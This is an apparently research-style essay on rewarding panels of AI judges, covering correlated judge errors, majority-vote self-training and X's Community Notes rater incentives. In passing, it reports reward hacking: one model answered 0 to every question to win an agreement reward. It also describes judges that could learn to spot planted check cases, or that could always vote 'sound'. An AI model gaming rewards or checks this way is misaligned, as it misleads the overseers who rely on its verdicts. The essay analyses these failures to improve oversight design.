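Checked answers are scarce, so crowdsourcing platforms have long mixed questions with known answers into the ordinary work, a practice that *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) describes as common in industry. Workers should not be able to recognise these questions, or they could be careful only with those. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can identify them collectively, which makes them useless as a check.

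A few known answers can be enough to measure a judge's quality. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of known answers should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so 20 for a worker who provides 400. Training a judge takes far more labelled cases. *JudgeLRM* used 100,000, and Damani and colleagues used 20,000. A judge under training might also learn to recognise planted cases, for instance by the style of the planted flaws, and become accurate only on those.

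Some results can be checked directly, by running a program's tests, putting a proof through a proof checker, or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. For other tasks, an operator can audit a sample of past verdicts by having experts examine the cases at length. A random sample has the same mix of cases as the ordinary work, but expert time is expensive. Auditing only the cases on which the judges disagreed costs less, but it can't reveal a mistake that all of them made.

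### When the checkable cases are easier

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) requires known-answer questions to have answers that are certain and to match the rest of the work in format and distribution. These requirements conflict when the work includes doubtful cases, which are hard to use as known-answer questions. The checked cases then tend to be easier than the rest.

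Suppose a judge is right 95 percent of the time on checkable cases and 70 percent of the time on other cases, and cannot tell the two kinds apart. If the trainer applies the Brier loss only to the checkable cases, the judge learns to report about 0.95 for the verdict it favours. On the other cases, this report has an expected loss of 0.2725, compared with 0.21 for a calibrated report of 0.7 and 0.25 for always reporting 0.5. So although the Brier loss is a proper scoring rule, training with it on checkable cases alone can make a judge's reports on unchecked cases worse than always reporting 0.5.

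Damani and colleagues found a milder version of this. Their model's calibration error was 0.21 on six datasets unlike the training questions, compared with 0.03 on familiar ones. That was still much better than the 0.46 for the model trained only on correctness. People also do worse on demanding cases. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports an experiment in which crowd workers drew boxes around objects in images, and their accuracy fell steadily as the images required more effort.

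The trainer can correct the imbalance if the checks cover every kind of case at a known rate. If experts check one easy case in five and one hard case in fifty, each checked hard case should count ten times as much as a checked easy one. This weighting restores the right average but makes the training signal noisier, and it can't help with a kind of case that nobody checks.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

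The main weakness of an accuracy reward is that it does not depend on what the other judges already contribute. Suppose three judges are each right 80 percent of the time but always make the same mistakes, so their majority verdict is also right 80 percent of the time. Three judges that are each right only 75 percent of the time, but err independently, reach the right majority verdict 84 percent of the time, yet each receives a smaller accuracy reward than the 80 percent judges.

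In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much real judges' errors overlap. The panel had nine models from seven families: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In two datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, they chose the better of two explanations. Each dataset had 1,000 items. For each item, 100 people provided labels, and the majority label served as the checked answer.

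Kohli recorded a 1 for each item a judge got wrong and a 0 for each it got right, then computed the correlation between these records for every pair of judges. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from comparing variances. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. The average of k errors with correlation φ has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The effective number of votes is the n that makes the two equal. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the effective number of votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

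Kohli also simulated what the majority vote would have achieved if the judges had kept their individual error rates, at three levels of difficulty, but had voted independently:

| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single judge (%) | Panel majority (%) | Predicted if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main dataset) | 2.18 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2 | 77.7 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2 | 88.7 | 96.3 |

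Better ways of combining the judges' votes closed little of the gap. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the panel's score on the main dataset from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. Across these datasets and a fourth, the best stable method closed at most 11 percent of the gap. A less stable method that used the correlations closed 21 percent on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

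Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem either. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). Asking the judges to reason before voting raised the average correlation to 0.456. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro increased the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, although its own accuracy was about average for the panel and would not alone have been a reason to remove it.

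The 94 percent figure is best read as a benchmark for hypothetical judges. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what models find hard, so the simulation probably counts some shared difficulty as lost independence. The labels are also debatable on many items, and models that reasonably take the minority view are all marked wrong together. But these problems explain only part of the result. On the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and on a separate set of comparisons with fixed answers it was worth 1.99.

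An audit of only the split votes would miss about 29 of the panel's 280 mistakes. In the main dataset, all nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1 percent of them.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 judges on the same three tasks and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. These figures apply to verdicts that are simply right or wrong. The same panels were worth between 2.3 and 3.75 independent human labels when the aim was to reproduce how human opinion divides on each item.

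They also tested every possible panel of five and of seven on these tasks and on a set of online comments. In all eight combinations of task and panel size, some other panel was both more accurate and more diverse in its errors than the panel of the most accurate individual judges. Replacing one or two members of that panel raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and its effective size, which is calculated from the variety of errors, by 25 to 56 percent. The judges removed ranked first to sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked 15th to 32nd.

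The accuracy gains are small and may be partly luck, because the search chose and scored the panels on the same items. The result is still direct evidence that individual accuracy is the wrong criterion for choosing a panel. It is weaker evidence about training, because neither experiment trained the judges or measured how an accuracy reward changes the overlap in their errors.

### Penalising shared errors

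Negative correlation learning keeps the accuracy reward and adds a penalty for errors that the members share. Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, credit the method to Liu and Yao. Its loss is the average individual error minus λ times the spread, which is the objective that Jeffares and colleagues later studied, with λ in place of β. Training moves each report pᵢ against

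(pᵢ − y) − λ(pᵢ − p̄)

The first part pulls the report towards the truth y, and the second pushes it away from the panel's mean p̄.

The penalty can only widen differences that already exist. If all five judges report 0.2 for a flawed answer, each is at the mean, so the second part is zero. Errors that all the judges share, which are the most dangerous kind for oversight, therefore get the same correction as under a plain accuracy reward.

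Too large a penalty makes predictions worse. In experiments with ensembles of 100 small networks, Reeve and Brown found that error on new data typically fell at first as λ increased, then rose sharply near λ = 1. They attribute this to a larger λ increasing the ensemble's effective capacity, which gives it more room to fit noise in the labels. For a simplified class of ensembles, they prove that the best λ is always below 1 if the data are noisy, as reference labels for judges usually are. Values near 1 also permit learner collusion.

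Whether the penalty helps depends heavily on how good the members already are. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers with four different ways of encouraging or discouraging diversity. Encouraging diversity improved 73 percent of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61 percent worse and did not significantly change another 29 percent. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks scored 71.49 percent with no penalty, 71.10 percent with the equivalent of λ = 0.5, and 70.16 percent at 0.9.

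Large networks do worse because most of their predictions are already confident and correct. If five judges all report 1 for a flawed answer, the only way to spread their reports is to lower some of them, which makes the average worse. Abe and colleagues found that the penalty mostly spread predictions that would have been correct, when ideally it would act only on cases the panel would otherwise get wrong. Large networks that predicted unbounded quantities could still benefit, since an overestimate by one can offset an underestimate by another.

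*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a prediction counts only as right or wrong, the effect of disagreement depends on the true labels, as it did in cases 1 and 2. A penalty for a majority-vote panel therefore has to apply to shared mistakes but not to shared correct votes, and telling them apart requires the checked answer.

The penalty could help or hurt language-model judges. On routine cases they are mostly confident and right, like the large networks, so a penalty would probably reduce accuracy. But Kohli's nine judges were each wrong on 28 to 36 percent of the main dataset, which leaves more room for useful disagreement. Abe and colleagues also found that the best ensembles used the strongest networks, even though these made very similar predictions. Li, Yu and Li's swaps suggest the opposite, probably because their judges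 differed less in ability than image classifiers from several generations. If so, replacing weak judges with much stronger ones is likely to help more than any penalty, and redundancy matters most when the available judges are about equally good.

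## What happens when each judge is rewarded for agreeing with the panel's own verdict?

An agreement reward needs only the panel's own verdict, so every case the panel handles can become training data, including cases no expert has time to examine. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, has used a similar reward for people.

The drawback is that the reward depends only on the votes, not on whether the verdict is right. If a judge earns 1 for matching the verdict and 0 otherwise, A, B and C earn 1 in both cases of the running example, although the verdict is wrong in case 2. The votes are the same in both cases, so training pushes D and E equally hard towards "flawed", even though this would correct their mistake in case 1 and make them wrong in case 2.

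If the judges report probabilities, the reward can be minus the squared distance between a judge's report and the panel's mean of 0.52. B and C do best in both cases and A does worst, even though A's 0.9 is the most accurate report in case 1. Every judge maximises this reward by reporting 0.52. If all five did so, the average individual error in case 1 would fall from 0.292 to 0.2304, but the panel's error would stay at 0.2304. The average would fall only because the judges' reports no longer differed, and those differences had kept the panel's error below the average individual error.

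### The feedback loop

With yes-or-no votes, the reports move to the extremes instead. Suppose five judges vote independently, each with probability p of voting "flawed" on a particular case. A judge that votes "flawed" matches the verdict if at least two of the other four do the same, and a judge that votes "sound" matches it if at least two of the others vote "sound". With X for the number of the other four who vote "flawed", the expected gain from voting "flawed" instead of "sound" is

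P(X ≥ 2) − P(X ≤ 2) = P(X ≥ 3) − P(X ≤ 1)

This is 0.296 at p = 0.6, 0.568 at p = 0.7 and 0.792 at p = 0.8. It is zero at p = 0.5 and negative below that. The formula does not depend on which verdict is correct. When "flawed" is slightly ahead, a policy gradient raises p, which makes a "flawed" majority more likely and increases the expected reward for voting "flawed". When "sound" is ahead, the gradient lowers p and reinforces "sound" votes in the same way.

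In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) generalise this result to models that generate their own rewards, whether from majority votes or from their own confidence. All such methods converge towards sharpening the model's initial distribution, concentrating probability on the answer that was most likely at the start. This helps if the model's initial confidence correlates with correctness, and fails badly if it doesn't.

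For a panel, the condition is that the majority should be right more often than a single judge. If the judges are independent and equally able, this holds on every case where each judge has a better than even chance of being right. Suppose the judges are right 80 percent of the time on 70 cases out of 100, and 30 percent of the time on the other 30, which are misleading. Before training, a single judge is right 65 percent of the time and a majority of five is right 71 percent of the time. If training makes every judge always give the answer that the judges gave more often before, each judge will be right on the first 70 cases and wrong on the other 30. Each judge's accuracy then rises by five percentage points to 70 percent, while the panel's falls by about one point to the same level.

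The judges also stop disagreeing. Before training, all five agree on about a third of the easier cases and a sixth of the misleading ones. After training, they agree on every case, so an operator who sends split votes to human experts would no longer send them any cases.

### Models trained on their own majority vote

This calculation assumes that training on one case has no effect on the others. The evidence from practice comes mostly from models that answer questions, usually in mathematics, rather than from judges. In the best-known method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model answers the same question many times, often 64. The most frequent answer becomes the label, and each attempt that matches it receives a reward of 1.

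Rewarding judges for agreeing with the panel's verdict can work surprisingly well. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) cite a run in which TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote on MATH-500 from 66.4 to 85.2 percent. After training, the model's single answers were more accurate, on average, than its majority vote had been at the start. Shifting its answers toward the initial majority on each question separately could not have achieved that, so training on some questions must have improved its answers to others.

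Other runs go badly. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports using TTRL to train Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. Accuracy rose from 7.5 to 22.1 percent, while training on the true answers to the same problems reached 62.7 percent. (The 62.7 percent figure is a ceiling, because the training problems were also the test problems.) The model's answers came to agree with one another much faster under the majority-vote reward than under true labels, and accuracy stopped improving once agreement neared its limit.

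The clearest failure appears in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026). After 846 steps of training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to every question. In one example, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. It earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit a majority-vote reward by answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

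This collapse happens because the same parameters produce the answers to all questions, and a fixed answer is the easiest way to make them agree. Sharpening alone doesn't explain it, since 0 was presumably not the model's most likely answer to the sucrose question at the start. The shortcut is even easier for judges, because they choose between only two verdicts. If 90 percent of the answers under review are sound, a panel that always votes "sound" earns the full agreement reward, is right 90 percent of the time and never catches a flaw.

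A study by He and colleagues found that models improved and then collapsed with every self-generated reward tried, and that the timing depended more on the model's initial ability than on engineering choices. In the comparison by Rahman and colleagues, only models specialised in mathematics benefited from majority-vote rewards. A small Llama model that had failed did improve after further training on mathematical text and worked solutions.

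### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Wilson and colleagues explain the good results by how training combines the questions in a batch. Each training step sums the gradients from all the questions and applies the sum to shared parameters. At practical batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. A single wrong label therefore has little influence even on its own question, but many wrong labels can do harm if they push the parameters in the same direction.

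Let a fraction ε of the B questions in a batch have a wrong majority. Let α be the average alignment among the errors these cause, and γ the average alignment among the correct gradients, where 0 means no shared direction. If individual errors are about as large as individual correct gradients, the sideways part of the combined error, as a fraction of the correct update, satisfies

misdirection² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1)α) / (1 + (B − 1)γ)

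Larger batches reduce misdirection much less when the errors are aligned. At the start of training, γ was about 0.02 in the model they studied most. With 30 percent wrong majorities and unaligned errors (α = 0), misdirection falls from 0.22 for a batch of 256 to 0.04 for a batch of 10,000. If the errors were as aligned as the correct gradients (α = 0.02), it would fall only from 0.35 to 0.30.

Experiments by Wilson and colleagues support this. When they flipped 20 percent of the true rewards at random, the expected update kept its direction. Its estimated cosine with the correct update was 1.01 (the excess over 1 is sampling error). When they flipped the same share by a rule based on response length, the cosine fell to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31 percent, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly the wrong way. The cosine for real majority votes was 0.997, so the errors in those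 votes behaved like random ones.

This agreement is stronger for single steps than for whole training runs. After 20 steps, majority-vote rewards had raised the accuracy of a 64-way majority vote on MATH-500 from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, while true labels had raised it to 84.5 percent. This may be partly because the errors of successive steps were slightly aligned.

Judges probably meet the condition less often than mathematics models do. A mistake in algebra is usually specific to one problem, but a judge that favours longer answers, or whichever answer comes first, makes the same kind of mistake from case to case. If most of the panel shares a bias, the panel's errors will be aligned, much like those of the length rule. This alignment between cases affects how much harm wrong majorities do in training, which is a separate problem from the one Kohli measured, where correlation between judges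 affects how often the majority is wrong.

### When does a wrong majority lock in?

Even if wrong votes cancel out in a large batch, a model that sees the same question repeatedly will eventually settle on one answer. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derive the probability that each of the leading answers wins. For a group of sampled answers in which a share f went to the winner, training changes each answer's logit (the score that determines its probability) in proportion to

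(the answer's share of the votes) × (1 if it won, otherwise 0, minus f)

If the five votes in the running example were samples from one model, "flawed" would gain 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and "sound" would lose 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If one of the three "flawed" votes had gone the other way, the changes would have been reversed. When two answers start nearly tied, a few chance votes can decide which one gets ahead. After that, the leader wins nearly every vote and the gap keeps growing.

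In the simplest case, where each answer has its own separate logit and training steps are small, the law is

P(runner-up wins) ≈ 1 − Φ(gap / (σ√η))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the gap is the initial difference between the top two logits, η is the effective step size, and σ measures the accumulated noise from the votes. In one of the paper's examples, the runner-up wins 30 percent of the time. Cutting the step size to a quarter doubles the fraction in brackets and lowers that chance to about 15 percent. Smaller steps therefore make the initial leader more likely to win, whether or not it is right. If the correct answer starts in third place, its chance of winning goes to zero as the steps get smaller.

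In a real network, answers share parameters, so lowering the probability of one unpopular answer can also lower one leading answer's probability more than the other's. The simple law then fits only if the step size is made 12 to 40 times larger. Hwang and colleagues therefore measured these side effects before training and simulated how the answers' probabilities would change. On multiple-choice questions, with three models from two families, the simulation predicted the final answers better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes. They counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95 percent probability. Where they continued training for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later changed its answer.

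An operator could use such a forecast to see which verdicts are about to become permanent, but not which of them are wrong. Experts could examine the cases that are still close, since a correction takes the least effort before a verdict locks in. Training on fresh cases would also help, because lock-in comes from repeatedly rewarding the same majority, while the cancellation that Wilson and colleagues describe needs many different questions.

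Lock-in is less destructive than collapse. He et al. report that training on small, specialised datasets avoided collapse even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong.

### A judge trained on its own consistency

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge this way. The judge is a model that compares two responses, writes a critique and names the better one, and it judges each pair eight times. A vote for the second response counts as +1 and a vote for the first as −1. The method adds the average of these votes to the average of the labels that earlier rounds of training gave the same pair, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. Each vote that matches the new label gets a reward of 1, and each vote that doesn't gets −1. If the sum is zero, every vote gets a reward of 0.

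The memory of earlier labels slows the feedback loop, because a narrow chance majority can't change an established label on its own. Suppose the current votes favour the first response by five to three, for an average of −0.25, while three of the four earlier labels favoured the second, for an average of +0.5. The sum is +0.25, so the label still favours the second response.

There is also a bonus of 0.1 for votes that match the label and whose critiques are among the most similar to the others. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the average scores on five benchmarks were:

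| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9 |
| Plain majority vote (TTRL) | 71.7 |
| Human labels | 72.5 |
| ConsistRM | 73.5 |
| ConsistRM without the critique bonus | 72.2 |
| ConsistRM without the memory | 70.4 |

A judge trained without human labels can do better than one trained with them, but that lead comes from the critique bonus, which a trainer could also add to human labels. Even without the bonus, the consistency reward did about as well as human labels. The memory seems essential, since a judge trained without it did slightly worse than an untrained one.

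The accuracy of the labels ConsistRM generated rose from 80 to 91.5 percent over 320 steps, so the judge didn't just reinforce its initial judgments. When Liang and colleagues removed the cases with wrong labels and trained again, the average score fell only slightly, from 73.5 to 73.3, as one would expect if the errors mostly cancelled out.

Liang and colleagues did use human labels in one step, when they removed training cases on which the model matched the label in all eight attempts. This filter probably had a modest effect, because unanimous votes all earn the same reward and so give almost no training signal when each reward is compared with the group average. But an operator without labels could not reproduce the filter, which removes unanimous votes only when they are right. The experiment also covers only one judge agreeing with itself. A panel of different models would give more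 independent opinions, but it would still have trouble with biases that all its members share.

### Withholding the reward when the majority is thin

One remedy is to reward agreement only when the majority is clear. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) require the leading answer to have at least 37.5 percent of the votes and a lead of more than 12.5 percentage points. They point out that the usual training algorithm gives thin majorities especially large influence because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. If a share f of the attempts match the majority, each match gets a weight of √((1 − f)/f), which is 1.73 when f is 25 percent and 0.33 when f is 90 percent.

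Their full method also penalises answers that are both rare and uncertain. On AIME 2025, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy to 26.9 percent, compared with 16.8 percent for TTRL. With twice as many samples per question, the gap was smaller, at 22.8 percent compared with 19.0 percent.

The thresholds seem to explain only part of the improvement. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the full method scored 8.4 percent on AIME 2025. Removing only the thresholds lowered the score to 3.9 percent, while removing only the penalty lowered it to 1.2 percent, below TTRL's 2.6 percent. On Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, the same model did worse than with TTRL because its answers were so scattered that it often got no positive reward.

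The penalty has no equivalent for judges who vote yes or no, because there are no rare third answers to rule out. The thresholds would also have to be stricter, since a three-to-two split clears both of them. The trainer might require four votes out of five, which would withhold the reward in both case 1 and case 2. This makes the remaining rewards more reliable on cases where each judge is likely to be right, and less reliable where each is likely to be wrong. If each judge has a 30 percent chance of being right, a simple majority is wrong 84 percent of the time, but when four or more judges agree, they are wrong 94 percent of the time. Unanimous mistakes like those Kohli found would pass any threshold.

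Yang and colleagues tried the opposite approach, giving less weight to questions on which a model's answers had become nearly identical. This and a vote weighted by confidence together raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on three benchmarks from 51.6 to 53.3 percent, compared with 78.7 percent from training on the true answers.

### Checking the votes with tools

Evidence from outside the panel is a more promising way to break the loop. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a second model turns each attempt at a problem into a short program and runs it. If the program's result matches the attempt's answer, that attempt gets extra votes. Suppose that in case 2 of the running example, a program confirmed D's reasoning and a confirmed vote counted three times. "Sound" would then win four votes to three, and the reward would go to D and E.

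Across five models, average scores on three mathematics benchmarks were 1.5 to 2.9 percentage points higher than with plain majority votes. On MATH-500, the gain was 0.2 points for the easiest problems and 2.0 for the hardest, where majorities are more often wrong. These improvements are modest, and they depend on the program not repeating mistakes in the reasoning, since it would then confirm the wrong answer.

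*JURY-RL*, which uses a formal verifier, is stricter. Both methods suit judges of code or mathematics better than judges of topics such as medical advice. If a tool can settle a case outright, the trainer has a checked answer and can use an accuracy reward instead.

### Leaving out the judge's own vote

Each judge's vote helps determine the verdict it is rewarded for matching. Rewarding each judge for matching the majority of the others would remove this influence, but it wouldn't change the average gradient if the votes are independent, yes-or-no, and cast by an odd number of judges. The two rewards differ only when the others are tied, because only then does the judge's own vote decide the verdict. In a tie, the ordinary agreement reward is 1 and the alternative is some other fixed amount, whichever way the judge votes. The difference between the rewards therefore doesn't depend on the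 judge's own vote, so it acts as a baseline and averages out of the gradient.

In the running example, the four judges other than A are tied, so A's vote doesn't affect its reward. The four judges other than D favour "flawed" by three to one, so D would earn more by voting "flawed", even in case 2.

The change matters more when there are many possible verdicts, such as scores from 1 to 10, because it stops a judge from being rewarded for a score that nobody else gave. Nobody appears to have tested it on judges. It still allows the worst shortcut, in which judges vote "sound" on every case and so always match one another. Preventing that requires comparing verdicts across cases, as scores that correct for chance agreement do.

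## What happened when people were rewarded for agreeing with the final decision?

X's Community Notes programme has rewarded people for agreeing with the final decision since 2022, and X publishes the ratings. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. The raters correspond to the panel of judges, and the note's status corresponds to their verdict. Only notes with the status Helpful appear under the post for everyone. The programme began as Birdwatch in January 2021 and was renamed in November 2022.

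### How ratings become a status

At first a note needed 84 percent Helpful ratings, which a large group of like-minded raters could supply by itself. In February 2022 Twitter, as X was then called, replaced this rule with a statistical model, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe. It predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n, with 1 for Helpful and 0 for Not Helpful, as

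predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is the rater's leniency. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which the model estimates from past ratings. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint and leniency. In the 2022 version, a note became Helpful if iₙ was at least 0.40 and Not Helpful if it was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between stayed at "Needs More Ratings".

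Suppose μ is 0.17, all raters are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and four fifths of them are at +0.7 on the scale and the rest at −0.7. A partisan note with iₙ = 0.1 and fₙ = 0.6 then has a predicted rating of 0.69 from the larger group and −0.15 from the smaller one, for an average of 0.52. A neutral note with iₙ = 0.4 and fₙ = 0 has a predicted rating of 0.57 from both groups. The averages are close, but only the neutral note is published.

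A note's status seems to be a useful signal, although it is not a verified answer. In a survey experiment, people who saw a misleading post with a note the model had scored highly were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the post than people who saw it alone. A persuasive but false note might have the same effect, so this is only indirect evidence that the verdicts are right.

### Two rewards for agreement

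The 2022 design used agreement to decide whose ratings counted. The model first gave every note a provisional label, and a rater's score was the share of their valid ratings that matched these labels. The model then ran again without raters who scored below 66 percent. This filter, together with similar ones for people who had written poor notes, removed roughly half of all raters and ratings.

Only the first five ratings of a note were valid, and only if they came within 48 hours of its creation. Both limits were meant to stop raters from copying. A note needed five ratings before it could get a label, and Twitter published the ratings data after 48 hours, so these early raters could not look up the label or each other's ratings first.

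The rules had changed a little by September 2025, according to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*. For notes written since May 2022, a rating is valid if it comes within 48 hours and before the note first gets a status, even if it is the sixth or the sixtieth. (If a note later flips between Helpful and Not Helpful, ratings from before the latest flip can count too.) The threshold is still 0.66, but the score is now

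(matching valid ratings − 10 × abusive notes rated Helpful) / valid ratings

A rater with 45 matches out of 50 who has endorsed one abusive note scores 0.70 and stays in. Endorsing a second abusive note lowers the score to 0.50, which excludes the rater.

Twitter introduced the other reward, Rating Impact, in September 2022. A contributor's Impact rises when their rating agrees with a note's eventual status and falls when it disagrees. Twitter announced that new contributors would start at zero and could write notes once they reached five. Writers can lose the ability to write notes if at least three of their five latest notes end up Not Helpful.

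Rating Impact gives raters a reason to choose notes carefully, because they earn nothing for rating a note that never gets a status. Suppose a rater gains one point for matching a note's status and loses one for a mismatch. A note with an obvious flaw might have a 50 percent chance of getting a status, and the rater might have a 90 percent chance of matching it. Rating that note is worth 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4 points on average. If those chances are 10 and 60 percent for a note on a disputed topic, rating it is worth 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.02 points. The rater would need to rate twenty disputed notes to earn as much, on average, as from one note with an obvious flaw.

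### Did raters start to conform?

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, treated the arrival of Rating Impact as a natural experiment. They used public ratings from June 2022 to May 2023, with 1 October 2022 as the cutoff. X doesn't release its estimates of raters' leanings, so the researchers reconstructed those estimates week by week with X's open-source code. They called the side of the scale with more raters the majority and the other side the minority.

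Their main measure of conformity asks how well a rater's leaning predicts the rating. If people vote their own views, they should rate notes from their own side higher, and fᵤ × fₙ should go together with the ratings. For 1,202 people who were active both before and after the cutoff, this correlation fell by a third. Other measures also moved:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between alignment and rating | 0.792 | 0.525 |
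| Raters on the minority side (%) | 41.6 | 36.2 |
| Average distance of minority raters from the centre | 0.522 | 0.413 |
| Posts on controversial topics whose first note became Helpful (%) | 6.1 | 12.6 |
| Posts on other topics whose first note became Helpful (%) | 6.2 | 19.9 |
| Squared error when predicting next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

Randomly reshuffling ratings between the two periods rarely produced a fall in correlation as large as the observed one (p = 0.004). The evidence for a change in minority raters' distance from the centre is weaker, because the intervals for the two figures overlap widely.

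Newcomers could have caused some of these shifts without anyone changing their behaviour. Alimohammadi and colleagues therefore compared people who had joined before October with people who joined between October and January. Over that period, the early group moved towards the majority by 0.049 on average, while the new group hardly moved. The share of the early group on the minority side fell from 31.4 to 24.8 percent. With a newer version of X's code, it fell only from 30.8 to 27.8 percent, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

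The new group is an odd comparison because it was under the same rule and might have conformed from the start, leaving little room to conform more. However, about half of its members were on the minority side, which doesn't look much like conformity.

Raters' avoidance of disputed topics fits the incentive best. Among 1,052 early users, the share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else's (p = 0.028). Their total number of ratings did not fall, so they seem to have moved to safer notes instead of leaving. When this happens, a panel gets fewer independent opinions on disputed cases, where they matter most.

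This result depends on an unreliable step, deciding which notes are controversial. The study's three automatic topic classifiers agreed on the topic of only 11 percent of the notes that all three could classify, mainly because a simple word-based classifier differed from the two language models. Still, all three lead to the same answer on whether controversial notes became Helpful less often than others, as does a definition based on how much a note divides raters.

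### Other explanations

Twitter introduced Rating Impact in the autumn of 2022, and in the same announcement said it would admit larger groups of contributors to Community Notes and show notes to more people. Elon Musk bought the company in late October, and the United States held midterm elections in November. The company relaxed its standard for a Helpful note at around the same time, which is why the share of Helpful notes rose on every kind of topic.

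That last change could explain much of the gap between topics. The model holds back notes that divide raters, so a lower threshold would let through more notes on sport than on politics even if nobody rated differently. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) attributes the undermoderation of polarizing content to the system's design.

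The timing is also less clear than a single cutoff suggests. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* reproduces a notice, issued after Musk's purchase, that extended the five-point requirement to contributors admitted before September unless they had already earned credit for a note of their own. The contributors whose ratings account for the fall in correlation may therefore still have been able to write notes for some weeks after 1 October. They could have changed their ratings in anticipation, but the study can't show that they did.

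Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the periods before and after the new model replaced the 84 percent rule. They found that raters' positions became less sharply divided into two camps from March 2022 onwards, half a year before Rating Impact. Alimohammadi and colleagues found a sudden extra drop in this division at their cutoff, using nine weeks on each side. But they estimated each week's positions from all ratings up to that week, so a gradual change in behaviour should appear as a drift. A sudden drop looks more like a change in who was rating or what they were rating.

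The rise in prediction error is ambiguous too. People who all vote for the expected consensus should be easier to predict, unless their guesses about the consensus vary a lot. Many new raters and topics arriving quickly would raise the error even if no one conformed.

Established minority raters therefore probably moved towards the majority and away from disputed topics in late 2022. The reward is a plausible but unproven cause. A better test would have introduced Rating Impact for a random half of the contributors.

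### What conformity would do to the verdict

Alimohammadi and colleagues also work out what would follow if raters did conform. In their model, a rater balances a private opinion r against a guess m about the eventual consensus and reports

a = ρr + (1 − ρ)m

where ρ is the weight on the private opinion. A rater who would privately give a note 0.2 but expects a consensus of 0.8 reports 0.5 if ρ is one half. The model assumes that ρ does not rise, and may fall, as a note becomes more controversial.

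If ρ = 1 for every note, the Community Notes algorithm recovers each note's true helpfulness as the numbers of raters and notes grow. Otherwise it settles on a wrong value for at least one note, however much data it has. It also places some raters with mild minority views on the majority side, so the minority looks smaller than it is. This matters because the algorithm is meant to find agreement between opposing sides. These results come from a model that assumes conformity, so they don't add to the evidence that it happened.

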